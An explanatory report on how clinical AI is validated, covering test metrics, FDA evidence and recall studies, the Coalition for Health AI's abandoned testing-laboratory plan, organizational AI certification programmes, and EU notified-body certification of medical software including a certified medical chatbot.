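# Validating clinical AI: the limits of third-party certification, training-data review and physician evaluation

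## What it means to validate clinical AI, and three common remedies

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions about individual patients. Examples include programs that look for tumours on scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or suggest a treatment. In *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the law for the US National Academy of Medicine, McNair and Price (2019) distinguish these systems from the AI that hospitals use for scheduling, paperwork or research, which regulators watch less closely.

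Validating a clinical AI system means gathering evidence that it works on the patients it will be used for. This is difficult because developers measure a model's accuracy on one set of patients and hospitals then use it on another. Generalization is how well a model performs on patients, sites and equipment absent from its development data. When people doubt that a model will generalize, they commonly propose one of three remedies: an outside body certifies the product, someone reviews the data used to develop it, or physicians judge whether to use it or whether to believe its output.

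Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for sale and publishes a list of those that contain AI. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the list had reached 1,614 devices by September 2026, and none used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Most analyse medical images.

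### How a model learns to read a chest scan

The developer of a model that reads chest scans for signs of lung cancer, for example, collects thousands of past scans and labels each with the right answer, such as a biopsy result or the verdict of several radiologists. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms calls this answer the reference standard, meaning the best available way to establish the patient's true condition.

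A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grayscale image, so a 500 by 500 image has 250,000. Small grids of weights, called filters, slide across the image and pick out edges and textures. Later layers of the model combine these into larger structures, and the last layer produces a score for the likelihood of cancer, such as a number between 0 and 1.

Training sets the model's parameters, which are the filter weights and its other internal values. The model scores a scan, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the right answer. Backpropagation then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A parameter w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. The developer repeats this for every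 scan, often many times. No programmer writes down what a tumour looks like, so the model's behaviour on a new scan depends heavily on the scans used to train it.

A model can fit its training scans too closely, learning accidental features of the collection along with the signs of disease. Engineers call this overfitting, and it makes the model do worse on new scans. To detect it, the developer keeps some scans out of training. Some of these, the tuning data, are used to compare candidate versions of the model, and others, the test data, are used to measure the finished version's performance. Engineers often call the tuning step "validation", but the FDA avoids that usage because its regulations give the word a specific meaning.

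### What the test numbers mean

The developer picks a threshold, and the model flags every scan that scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are in fact sick, and it depends directly on how common the disease is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

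Suppose the chest-scan model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a referral hospital where 200 of every 1,000 scanned patients have cancer, it flags 180 of them along with 80 people without cancer, so 69% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where 10 of every 1,000 have cancer, the same model flags 9 of them along with 99 people without cancer. Only about 8% of its flags are correct there, and radiologists would soon learn to distrust it.

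Developers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging patients, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to what happens on a ward. If a new scanner raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but the model would flag many more healthy people.

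### Why a good result may not carry over

Test scans often come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training scans. A high score on them is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar patients, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform at a rural clinic with an older scanner.

The general name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it now receives. The new patients may be older or sicker, or have other diseases. Images may look different because another manufacturer's machine produces a different contrast or a technician positions patients differently. The data can also change over time. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, gave MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the hypothetical example of a chest X-ray model tested on images from before 2020. Once COVID-19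 arrived, some patients' lungs looked different, and no test on the older images could have shown how the model would handle them.

A hospital can test the model on its own past scans before relying on it, which is called local validation. It can also keep measuring the model's performance once it is in use, which is called postmarket monitoring. Both require staff, data and correct answers to compare the model's output against.

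The model itself can also change. A locked model gives the same output for the same input because its parameters stay fixed until the developer updates them. An adaptive model keeps adjusting its parameters in use, so its answer to the same scan may differ from one month to the next. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI products it had authorized by then typically had locked algorithms. Even when a model is locked, the patients and scanners still change, and each update produces a model that differs from the one the developer tested.

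### How much evidence devices have when they reach the market

Nearly all of these devices enter the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require clinical testing.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public records for all 903 AI-enabled devices listed up to the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 were cleared through 510(k). The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), reported that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not indicate whether there had been one for 180 (20%). Among the 505 studies, 193 were described as retrospective (using data already collected), 41 as prospective without randomization and 12 as randomized trials, while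 the design of the other 259 was not stated. The records gave results by sex for only 145 devices and by age group for 117, so a hospital with many elderly patients could seldom look up how a device performs on them. Sensitivity was available for 183 devices and the AUC for 82. A few devices had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

This count covers only public documents. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more than the agency published, and Windecker and colleagues did not search the journals for further studies. Some products, such as software that arranges a radiologist's work list, may not need a clinical study at all. The figures therefore show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a device works well, not that a quarter of devices work badly.

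Even when a study exists, it may show little. Chouffani El Fassi's team had earlier found no clinical validation data for 226 of 521 authorized devices, even though it defined a prospective study generously. He told MedTech Dive that a physician trying an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rating its usefulness from 1 to 5 would count. In a stricter search, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of 1,357 authorized devices to a registered clinical trial, and three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The search relied on links from FDA summary pages, so it will have missed any trials those pages omit.

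AI devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled in a study by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recall events between them, counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 occurred within a year of clearance. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 2.0 for those with prospective validation. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation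 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

That is an association, and manufacturers who skip validation may differ from the rest in other ways. Public companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues also did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which later work linked to recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed up the 903 devices and found a similar raw pattern: manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no record either way. But recalls also affected 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for hardware and other features, the study estimated that devices with no record either way had 1.39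 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference.

Recalls are a rough proxy for failure to generalize, because a manufacturer can recall a product only after somebody notices a fault. If a chest-scan model misses more tumours at one hospital than at another, the difference may never be noticed. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. None of these counts covers the whole field, because the FDA regulates only some health AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

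### The three remedies

Third-party certification is a formal finding, by a body independent of the developer and the buyer, that a product or an organization meets a stated standard. In its most demanding form, the certifier assembles its own scans, has experts label them, runs the model and compares its answers with the experts' labels. This tests the model's behaviour directly and requires no knowledge of its training. Certifiers may also examine a developer's procedures and documents, which are less direct evidence of how the model behaves. One good test could serve hundreds of hospitals that could never run their own, and a common standard would let buyers compare rival products.

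In a training-data review, a consultant, regulator or buyer examines the data used to develop a model, without running the model. They check how many scans there were, how old the patients were, how many hospitals the images came from, which scanners produced them and how reliable the labels are. If every training scan came from a single machine, a hospital with a different machine has reason to be cautious before it spends anything on testing.

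Physician evaluation covers two jobs. In a suitability judgement, the physician decides before using the tool whether it fits the patient, by comparing the patient with a description of the training data. A physician might decline to use the chest-scan model on a 19-year-old after reading that it was trained on people over 50. This judgement requires an honest and detailed description of the data. In an output check, the physician runs the model and then decides whether its answer is right, for instance by looking at the spot it marked. The physician needs the time and skill to read the scan independently, and has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it.

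American law already relies on the output check. As McNair and Price explain, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the chest-scan model remains a regulated device.

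### Paragon's objection to all three

Coleman (2026) argues in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the remedies all cost too much, reveal little about the individual patient, and are poorly suited to adaptive systems.

The cost argument is strongest against certification. A certifier would need images for every category of device, from varied patients and many generations of scanner, and specialists to label them. Coleman expects certification to be too expensive for rural and other poorly funded hospitals, which would widen the gap between them and rich ones. He bases this on what the work would require, not on actual prices. He concedes that a training-data review avoids the expense of collecting and labelling new images, so the cost argument against it is much weaker.

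Coleman argues that a model responds to features of an individual patient's image, while certificates and data summaries describe populations. A training set can include every age group and ethnicity and still consist of scans that look much alike. A patient whose scan looks unusual may then get an unreliable answer despite belonging to a well-represented group. This is right, but the same limitation applies to most medical evidence. Drug trials also report averages, and physicians prescribe based on them. The suitability judgement does consider the individual, but only through demographic traits. Coleman doubts that physicians would read a data description for each patient, given how often they neglect drug labels, and notes that manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep such descriptions vague.

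The objection about adaptive systems is that the findings of a one-time inspection apply only until the model's parameters change. Coleman acknowledges that the FDA has historically authorized only locked devices, which makes this partly a future concern, but he adds that a locked model raises the same problem whenever its developer updates the parameters.

By physician evaluation Coleman means only the suitability judgement, so his objections do not apply to the output check. He also considers only devices that analyse images. He argues instead for a voluntary tool that would compare each patient's image with a device's training and test images. Paragon Health Institute (2026), which published the paper, launched its health AI programme under Coleman in January 2026, and one declared aim was to fight state and federal regulation that it considers harmful. It says it accepts no industry funding.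 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as an influential conservative think tank, led by a former economic aide to President Trump. None of this makes Coleman's objections wrong, but they come from an advocate and need checking against what happens when people try the remedies.

A hospital considering the chest-scan model can ask four questions about each remedy. The first is what it detects. A certifier's test might reveal that the model misses small tumours on one make of scanner, whereas a data review could only raise the suspicion. The second is what it misses. A radiologist who examines every spot the model marks may still overlook a tumour it left unmarked. The third is how much money or time it takes, and whether the burden falls on the developer once, on each hospital that buys the product, or on the physician with every patient. The fourth is how long the finding stays valid,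 given that the developer may update the model or the hospital may replace its scanners.

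## The US plan for AI testing laboratories, and the certificates that followed

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, proposed third-party certification through a national network of laboratories that would test clinical AI before hospitals bought it. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published online in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023, Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024) observed that the United States had no public, nationwide mechanism for evaluating health AI objectively and following its effects on patients. They proposed a public-private partnership whose "assurance laboratories" would test models by agreed methods and share the results widely.

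Health systems were under growing pressure to adopt AI but had no formal way to evaluate it, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency lacked the staff to police the technology, and he backed CHAI's effort, Reader (2024) reported for Politico. Two senior federal health officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members. CHAI envisioned about 30 laboratories, each holding data on patients from its region. A developer whose model was meant for urban Black patients, for example, could then test it on new data from such patients.

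The plan appealed mainly to hospitals that couldn't test models themselves. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* rejected an approach that would disadvantage smaller hospitals because they lack the resources of large academic centres. It also found laboratories run by large AI developers unattractive on ethical grounds. John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, chaired CHAI's board.

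### What a laboratory would do

CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* lists the work planned for the testing laboratories: measuring accuracy and bias, comparing performance across groups of patients, simulating deployment, testing models with health professionals and monitoring them after deployment. CHAI meant to start with organizations that already tested models before deployment and certify them against ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) later divided the work among a customer (typically the model's developer), a "data controller" that holds patient records, and an assurance provider that runs the test.

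The developer of the chest-scan model would first settle on the version to test, state what the model is for and write a data specification. The specification might be for low-dose CT scans of people over 50, taken on machines from several manufacturers. A hospital with suitable records would quote a price, assemble the scans and attest that they met the specification.

Without seeing the model's output, radiologists then label the scans that have no conclusive biopsy result. If they disagree, they need a rule for choosing the label, such as a majority vote. Labelling errors wrongly raise or lower the model's score, so poor labels make a poor test however many scans the laboratory has.

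The model then runs on the scans inside a secure computing environment, so the hospital keeps control of its records and the developer keeps control of its code. The closest CHAI came to a working laboratory used this design. In May 2025, CHAI announced that BeeKeeperAI, a technology company, would test heart-failure models on de-identified records from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine.

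Finally, the laboratory compares the model's answers with the labels. It calculates sensitivity and specificity for all patients, and separately by age, sex, ethnicity or type of scanner. Hill's handbook requires the provider to issue a letter covering the version of the algorithm, the attestation about the data and the model's outputs, and to keep a copy of the product it tested. A hospital can therefore check whether it is buying the version that was tested, but the letter does not cover later updates.

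Shah and colleagues wanted some laboratories to also simulate what would happen if a hospital acted on a model's output, given its policies and staffing. If the chest-scan model flags 108 people in every 1,000 and a clinic can follow up only 50, the clinic can't tell from the model's high accuracy on past scans which patients will go without a follow-up appointment.

### How many patients a test needs

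The number of patients depends on how precisely the laboratory wants to measure performance. For sensitivity, the usual approximation is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of sick patients, p the expected sensitivity, d the acceptable margin of error and z a constant, 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a laboratory needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 sick patients. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

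Healthy patients don't count towards this figure. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have cancer, the laboratory must collect data on about 13,900 unselected patients to find 139 with the disease. It needs more if buyers want to know how the model performs in particular groups. Eight groups of patients and four types of scanner make 32 combinations, each of which needs its own 139 patients with cancer.

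| What the laboratory measures to within 5 points | Sick patients | Unselected patients at 1% prevalence | Scans in an enriched sample, half sick and half healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 139 | 13,900 | 278 |
| Sensitivity in each of 8 groups | 1,112 | 111,200 | 2,224 |
| Sensitivity in each of 8 groups on each of 4 scanner types | 4,448 | 444,800 | 8,896 |

The figures for unselected patients assume that the groups are equally large, but they rarely are. If one group makes up 5% of the population and has the same cancer rate as everyone else, finding 139 people with cancer in that group alone requires a sample of about 278,000 people.

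An enriched sample avoids most of this work. The laboratory searches hospital archives for patients known to have had cancer and adds a similar number without it, which cuts the basic test from 13,900 scans to 278. If three radiologists each spent five minutes on every scan, they would need about 70 hours in total for the 278 scans. The largest enriched sample in the table would take them 2,224 hours, which is more than one person works in a year.

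With 139 healthy patients, however, the laboratory can measure a specificity of 90% only to within 5 points. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, a specificity of 85% means that about 6% of flagged patients have cancer, while a specificity of 95% means that 15% do. A hospital planning follow-up scans would want to know which figure is closer to the truth. The laboratory can narrow the range by adding more healthy patients, who are plentiful, but correcting the selection of patients with cancer is harder. An archive contains the cancers that somebody found, which may be easier to see than the ones doctors missed, so the test can overstate the model's sensitivity.

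The laboratory can also reduce the burden by pooling results. Instead of measuring all 32 combinations separately, it reports one result for each group across all scanners and one for each scanner type across all groups. With 1,112 sick patients spread evenly, each group has 139 and each scanner type 278, which gives margins of 5 and 3.5 points. Each combination has only about 35, with a margin of 10 points. Suppose the model finds just 60% of tumours in one group on one type of scanner, and 90% everywhere else. The pooled sensitivity is 82.5% for that group and about 86% for that scanner type. The laboratory might notice the group's low result without realizing that one type of scanner is responsible. More elaborate statistical methods estimate each combination using data from the others as well. They work well when the model performs similarly across groups, but they pull an unusual group's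 result towards the average.

Coleman's argument that certification costs too much is therefore strong against a laboratory that promises separate results for every kind of patient on every machine, but much weaker against an enriched test of one device in a few large groups. Coleman also notes that certifying a device separately at each hospital, with that hospital's own data, would cost each hospital less but cost more in total.

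### The objections, and CHAI's answers

Nobody settled who should pay for the tests. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes a discussion of the question among about 80 people from member organizations at CHAI's summit in October 2024. Participants agreed that a developer seeking a test before FDA review should pay for it. They disagreed about who should pay when a hospital wanted to know whether a product would suit its own patients. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should pay, since it already pays for its own checks, and suggested that the hospital and developer could split the bill. Others pointed out that developers would pass the cost on in their prices, and that a developer who pays for a test may expect a favourable result.

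CHAI replied that the tests would be fairly cheap. Halamka promised membership dues on a sliding scale. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, argued that testing models on existing records would cost less than clinical trials at several hospitals. He is surely right about the cost, but tests on existing records also reveal less. They can show whether a model would have spotted a tumour, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the flag or whether the patient would have lived longer. Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, told Reader that he preferred government-regulated trials at multiple sites for this kind of validation.

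Conflicts of interest drew the sharpest criticism. Halamka expected major universities to host the laboratories, and many of them develop AI themselves or work with large technology companies that do. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that some reviewers ran their own AI incubators and might be judging competitors' products. A CHAI staff member at the summit pointed to manufacturing, where a laboratory may both make and validate products if it makes detailed disclosures. The FDA lacked authority to regulate assurance laboratories, according to the agency official Troy Tazbaz in Medtech Insight's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap*.

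Hill's handbook turned CHAI's reply into rules. Providers must disclose financial ties, may not withhold adverse data and may not link payment to a particular result. A company that both supplies data and sells AI must keep the two businesses separate. These rules address the obvious abuses but leave the developer with much control. As the customer, the developer writes the data specification and is responsible for accepting the quality of the data. It could specify scans from the hospitals where its model does best. Under the handbook, it also decides whether to publish, so it could keep a bad result to itself, although CHAI had earlier promised that results would be public.

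Developers feared losing trade secrets, especially if a rival institution housed the laboratory. Secure testing environments partly address that concern, and the handbook requires each provider to obtain an outside audit of its security controls. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports Anderson's assurance that CHAI's model card, a standard summary of a product, doesn't require companies to reveal their intellectual property.

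Smaller companies also worried that large ones would write the standards to suit themselves. Punit Soni, the head of the start-up Suki AI, told Reader that working only with technology giants increased the risk of regulatory capture. Anderson replied that small firms should join the coalition and that it would be a failure if academic institutions and big technology companies ran it alone. He said 1,800 organizations had signed up by March 2024, over 600 of them health systems. Joining addresses the concern only partly at best, because a start-up with one vote among so many has little say over which laboratory tests its product.

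The range of medical AI made expertise a practical obstacle for the laboratories. A participant at the summit compared it to the difference between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A laboratory that specialized in one kind of imaging software might find too few customers to survive, while one that accepted every kind of product might lack the expertise to test them well. Coleman, citing *The Challenges of Establishing Assurance Labs for Health Artificial Intelligence* by Jesse Ehrenfeld and Keith Woeltje (2024), adds that a certifier would have to keep up with advances in every category of device. CHAI partly addressed the problem by writing testing frameworks for specific uses, such as predicting sepsis, so that each laboratory wouldn't have to design its own methods.

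### Why CHAI dropped the plan

The schedule slipped repeatedly. In March 2024 CHAI said it would help establish laboratories by the end of the summer. In August it promised to announce the first two by the end of the year. In September Andrea Palm, the deputy secretary of health and human services, announced that the government would launch a national network. Anderson said he did not know what that meant, and the government never launched it. UMass Chan Medical School and MITRE, a nonprofit that advises government agencies, had announced their own laboratory in March 2024. The university's Health AI Assurance Lab offers physical and digital spaces for developing and testing AI.

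Anderson told Fierce Healthcare, for its article *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, that the concept collapsed in early 2025, near the start of President Trump's second term. He attributed this to a series of moments, including a conversation with one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country. The hospital told him that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Anderson concluded that doctors and nurses wanted help monitoring models in use more than they wanted tests before purchase.

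This is an executive's later account of one unnamed hospital, and it gives no breakdown of the spending. Even so, it shows a weakness in the plan. A laboratory's certificate would have saved the hospital some of the work of choosing a model, but the hospital would still have needed staff to watch for changes in its patients, scanners and software. There is little evidence here of what a laboratory test would have cost, because the network never got far enough to establish a price. The account could even support the case for sharing the work. One participant at the 2024 summit guessed that health systems, each working alone, were spending hundreds of millions of dollars in total, so that the quality of any evaluation depended on what each hospital could afford.

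An executive who had worked closely with CHAI gave Fierce Healthcare a less flattering explanation, saying on condition of anonymity that the organization had rushed to promise products before its members agreed on what most needed doing. The two accounts are compatible, because if CHAI had asked its members earlier, it might have learned of their interest in monitoring before it promised them laboratories.

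Local testing was already fairly common in the United States, though uneven. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had evaluated models on their own health system's data for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

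Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" could describe anything from a quick comparison to a careful study. Even if every "yes" counts as a check, about four in ten of the hospitals that used predictive models had not checked the models' accuracy locally. Poor, independent hospitals that buy their models are the least likely to have tested them, which fits the concern that led to the laboratories.

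CHAI did not announce its change of direction until June 2025. It would certify "assurance resource providers" instead of AI testing laboratories. Most of these providers sell software for managing the AI that hospitals already use, though BeeKeeperAI, which tests models, was an exception. The two services differ a great deal, although Anderson called the change one of naming. A company can help a hospital keep track of 100 AI tools without testing whether any of them can detect cancer. According to the start-up Signal1, one of the providers, CHAI told them in February 2026 to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified.

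Federal health officials attacked CHAI in October 2025, several months after it abandoned the laboratories. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of health and human services, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused the Biden administration of handing a regulator's duties to a private group backed by large companies. In their Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they said the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories that it could not hold accountable. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition, although Anderson said no healthcare provider did.

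The officials overstated CHAI's power. No developer needed its approval to sell a product, and CHAI described the laboratories as separate from any government regulatory process. The officials' point about conflicts of interest was fair, and investors and Republican lawmakers had been making it since 2024. Critics of the industry were also unhappy with the outcome. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* faults CHAI for failing to develop independent benchmarks and, after three years, turning to priorities such as protecting intellectual property.

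A smaller version of the idea survives at the American Heart Association, which is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory to validate AI that predicts cardiovascular and related diseases. Fierce Healthcare describes it as similar in concept to CHAI's laboratories but narrower. Covering only one branch of medicine makes the problem of expertise more manageable, because the laboratory can use the same specialists and many of the same records for one model after another. However, it would not help a hospital that wants to buy a chest-scan model.

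### Certificates for organizations

Most of the programmes that followed certify organizations instead of products. The Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits hospitals, has the largest potential reach. It partnered with CHAI in June 2025 and said the two would promote good practice in over 80% of American healthcare organizations (Joint Commission, 2025). They published guidance that September, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026.

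The Joint Commission's certification standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency and training. 24x7, a trade magazine about medical equipment, notes that the certification does not validate individual AI products. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that it also does not judge whether a hospital has chosen an appropriate use for a product. CHAI's playbooks provide a framework for meeting the standards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The coalition therefore still has a role in certification, though it no longer plans to have laboratories test models.

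The Joint Commission designed the programme for small rural clinics as well as major health systems, its leaders told Olsen (2026) in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*. Applicants do not need Joint Commission accreditation. But the first network to earn the certificate was Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest in New Jersey, which announced the news in July in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). Its head of medical informatics said it had been refining its AI governance for years, Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*. This one early success doesn't show whether a rural clinic could earn the certificate too.

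24x7's report of the launch does not state a fee. For many hospitals, the fee may matter less than the work required to qualify, which includes monitoring their AI, training staff and documenting both. Anderson's unnamed hospital was already spending millions a year on this kind of oversight.

URAC, another independent accreditor, launched an AI programme in 2025 and announced its first three accreditations in August 2026. They went to Guidehealth, which makes and uses software for managing the care of groups of patients; RediMinds, an AI consultancy that also handles payment disputes; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy. None is a hospital. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes a review of how organizations manage AI day to day, including risk, monitoring and human oversight.

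Such a review led RediMinds, for example, to write formal rules on "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, and to restrict what employees could enter into public chatbots. Laboratory testing of RediMinds's own software would not have shown the need for these rules, but a chatbot policy is not evidence that the software gives correct answers.

In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced the programme closest to the chest-scan example. It will accredit radiology facilities on how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Imaging AI makes up most of the FDA's list, so radiology departments have more of these products to oversee than most other departments. They also have the specialists who can check a model's output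 against a scan.

An inspector visiting such a department could discover that nobody had tested the chest-scan model on local patients, that staff didn't know how to report errors, or that the vendor had installed an update without anyone checking its effect. A laboratory in another state would learn none of this, but it could discover that the model missed small tumours on one make of scanner. The inspector would find this fault only if the department had already recorded it. An organization's certificate can also remain useful after the model changes, provided the department retests each new version, whereas the test result in a product certificate applies to the version the laboratory ran.

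Even with good procedures, a hospital needs enough cases to measure a model's performance. A small hospital that scans 1,000 people a year, of whom 1% have cancer, sees about 10 cancers. It would take nearly 14 years to collect the 139 needed to measure the model's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. In the meantime, its staff could track the share of scans that the model flags, which requires no labels. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the model would flag about 108 people a year. If a new scanner reduced the model's specificity to 80%, that number would rise to 207, and the staff would probably notice within months. But if the model's sensitivity fell to 60% instead, the number would drop only to 105, well within normal yearly variation. To detect that loss, the hospital would have to follow up patients whom the model had not flagged and combine its results with those of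 other hospitals.

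## European certification of medical AI by notified bodies

The American schemes are voluntary, but in the European Union a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A notified body is an organization, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products against EU law. The certificate lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on its product and sell it in every member state.

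The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), governs most devices. In February 2026, 52 notified bodies could issue MDR certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026), funded by the European Commission. One of them, the Dutch company Scarlet, specializes in medical software, as Medtech Insight's *Latest Notified Body Designated Under the EU’s MDR Is A Software Specialist* reports.

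### Which software needs a certificate

The MDR sorts devices into four classes of rising risk. Its Rule 11 classifies software by the intended use of its output and how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

| Class | Software under Rule 11 | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software that neither informs diagnosis or treatment nor monitors the body | Usually the manufacturer alone |
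| IIa | Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | A notified body |
| IIb | The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, or where a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger | A notified body |
| III | Software that informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | A notified body |

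Class IIa covers a fairly wide range of software. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* describes a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The company put it in class IIa because clinicians who later read the note may base decisions on it. Rule 11 has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a health professional can review independently.

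Whether software needs a certificate depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it for medical use needs no certificate, even if physicians consult it about their patients every day.

### What the notified body examines

The usual assessment has two parts. Auditors examine the manufacturer's procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring products (its quality management system) and check whether staff follow them. Other assessors read the technical documentation, which describes what the product is for, how it works, what could go wrong and how the manufacturer tested it. The documentation includes a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer argues from published studies, trials or its own tests that the device is safe and performs as intended.

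Assessors read the file on every class III device. For most class IIa and IIb products, they read the files for only a representative sample of the manufacturer's products, so a certificate can cover a product whose file no assessor has read yet.

An assessor reviewing the file on the chest-scan model would ask whether the test patients resembled the intended ones, whether the test scans were separate from the training scans, and who labelled the test scans. The assessor would not normally run the model on new scans. The MDR lets a notified body demand further tests or do its own, but to test this model itself, the body would need the labelled scans and radiologists that CHAI's laboratories were supposed to supply. European certification is therefore mostly a check on the manufacturer's evidence. It can expose a badly designed study or a claim that goes beyond the data, but an assessor who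 suspects that the reported sensitivity is too high can't tell by how much.

### Prof. Valmed, a certified chatbot

Prof. Valmed is a subscription chatbot that answers health professionals' questions about diagnosis and treatment. In April 2025 VDE, a German technology organization, announced in *Medical co-pilot* (2025) that a notified body had certified the chatbot in class IIb. VDE had an interest in the certification because it had helped to write the quality system and technical documentation and had co-founded the company that developed the software.

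The most detailed account of the process is *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, in which the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health relays what the manufacturer's founders told it. The notified body, mdc, had no precedent for such a product. Discussions took 18 months and produced thousands of pages of documentation. The chatbot uses GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to search a closed library of 2.5 million medical documents and summarize what it finds. The manufacturer declared GPT-4 to be "software of unknown provenance", meaning a component whose development it cannot document. It could therefore test the finished chatbot but not vouch for how OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

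The company tested the chatbot in three phases, using about 900 questions. It first asked hundreds of questions several times each to see whether the answers stayed consistent. It then compared the chatbot with board-certified specialists, and finally had health professionals from different backgrounds try it. Hardian Health reports a "safety index" of 0.26 and calls the risk of harm very low, but does not explain the scale.

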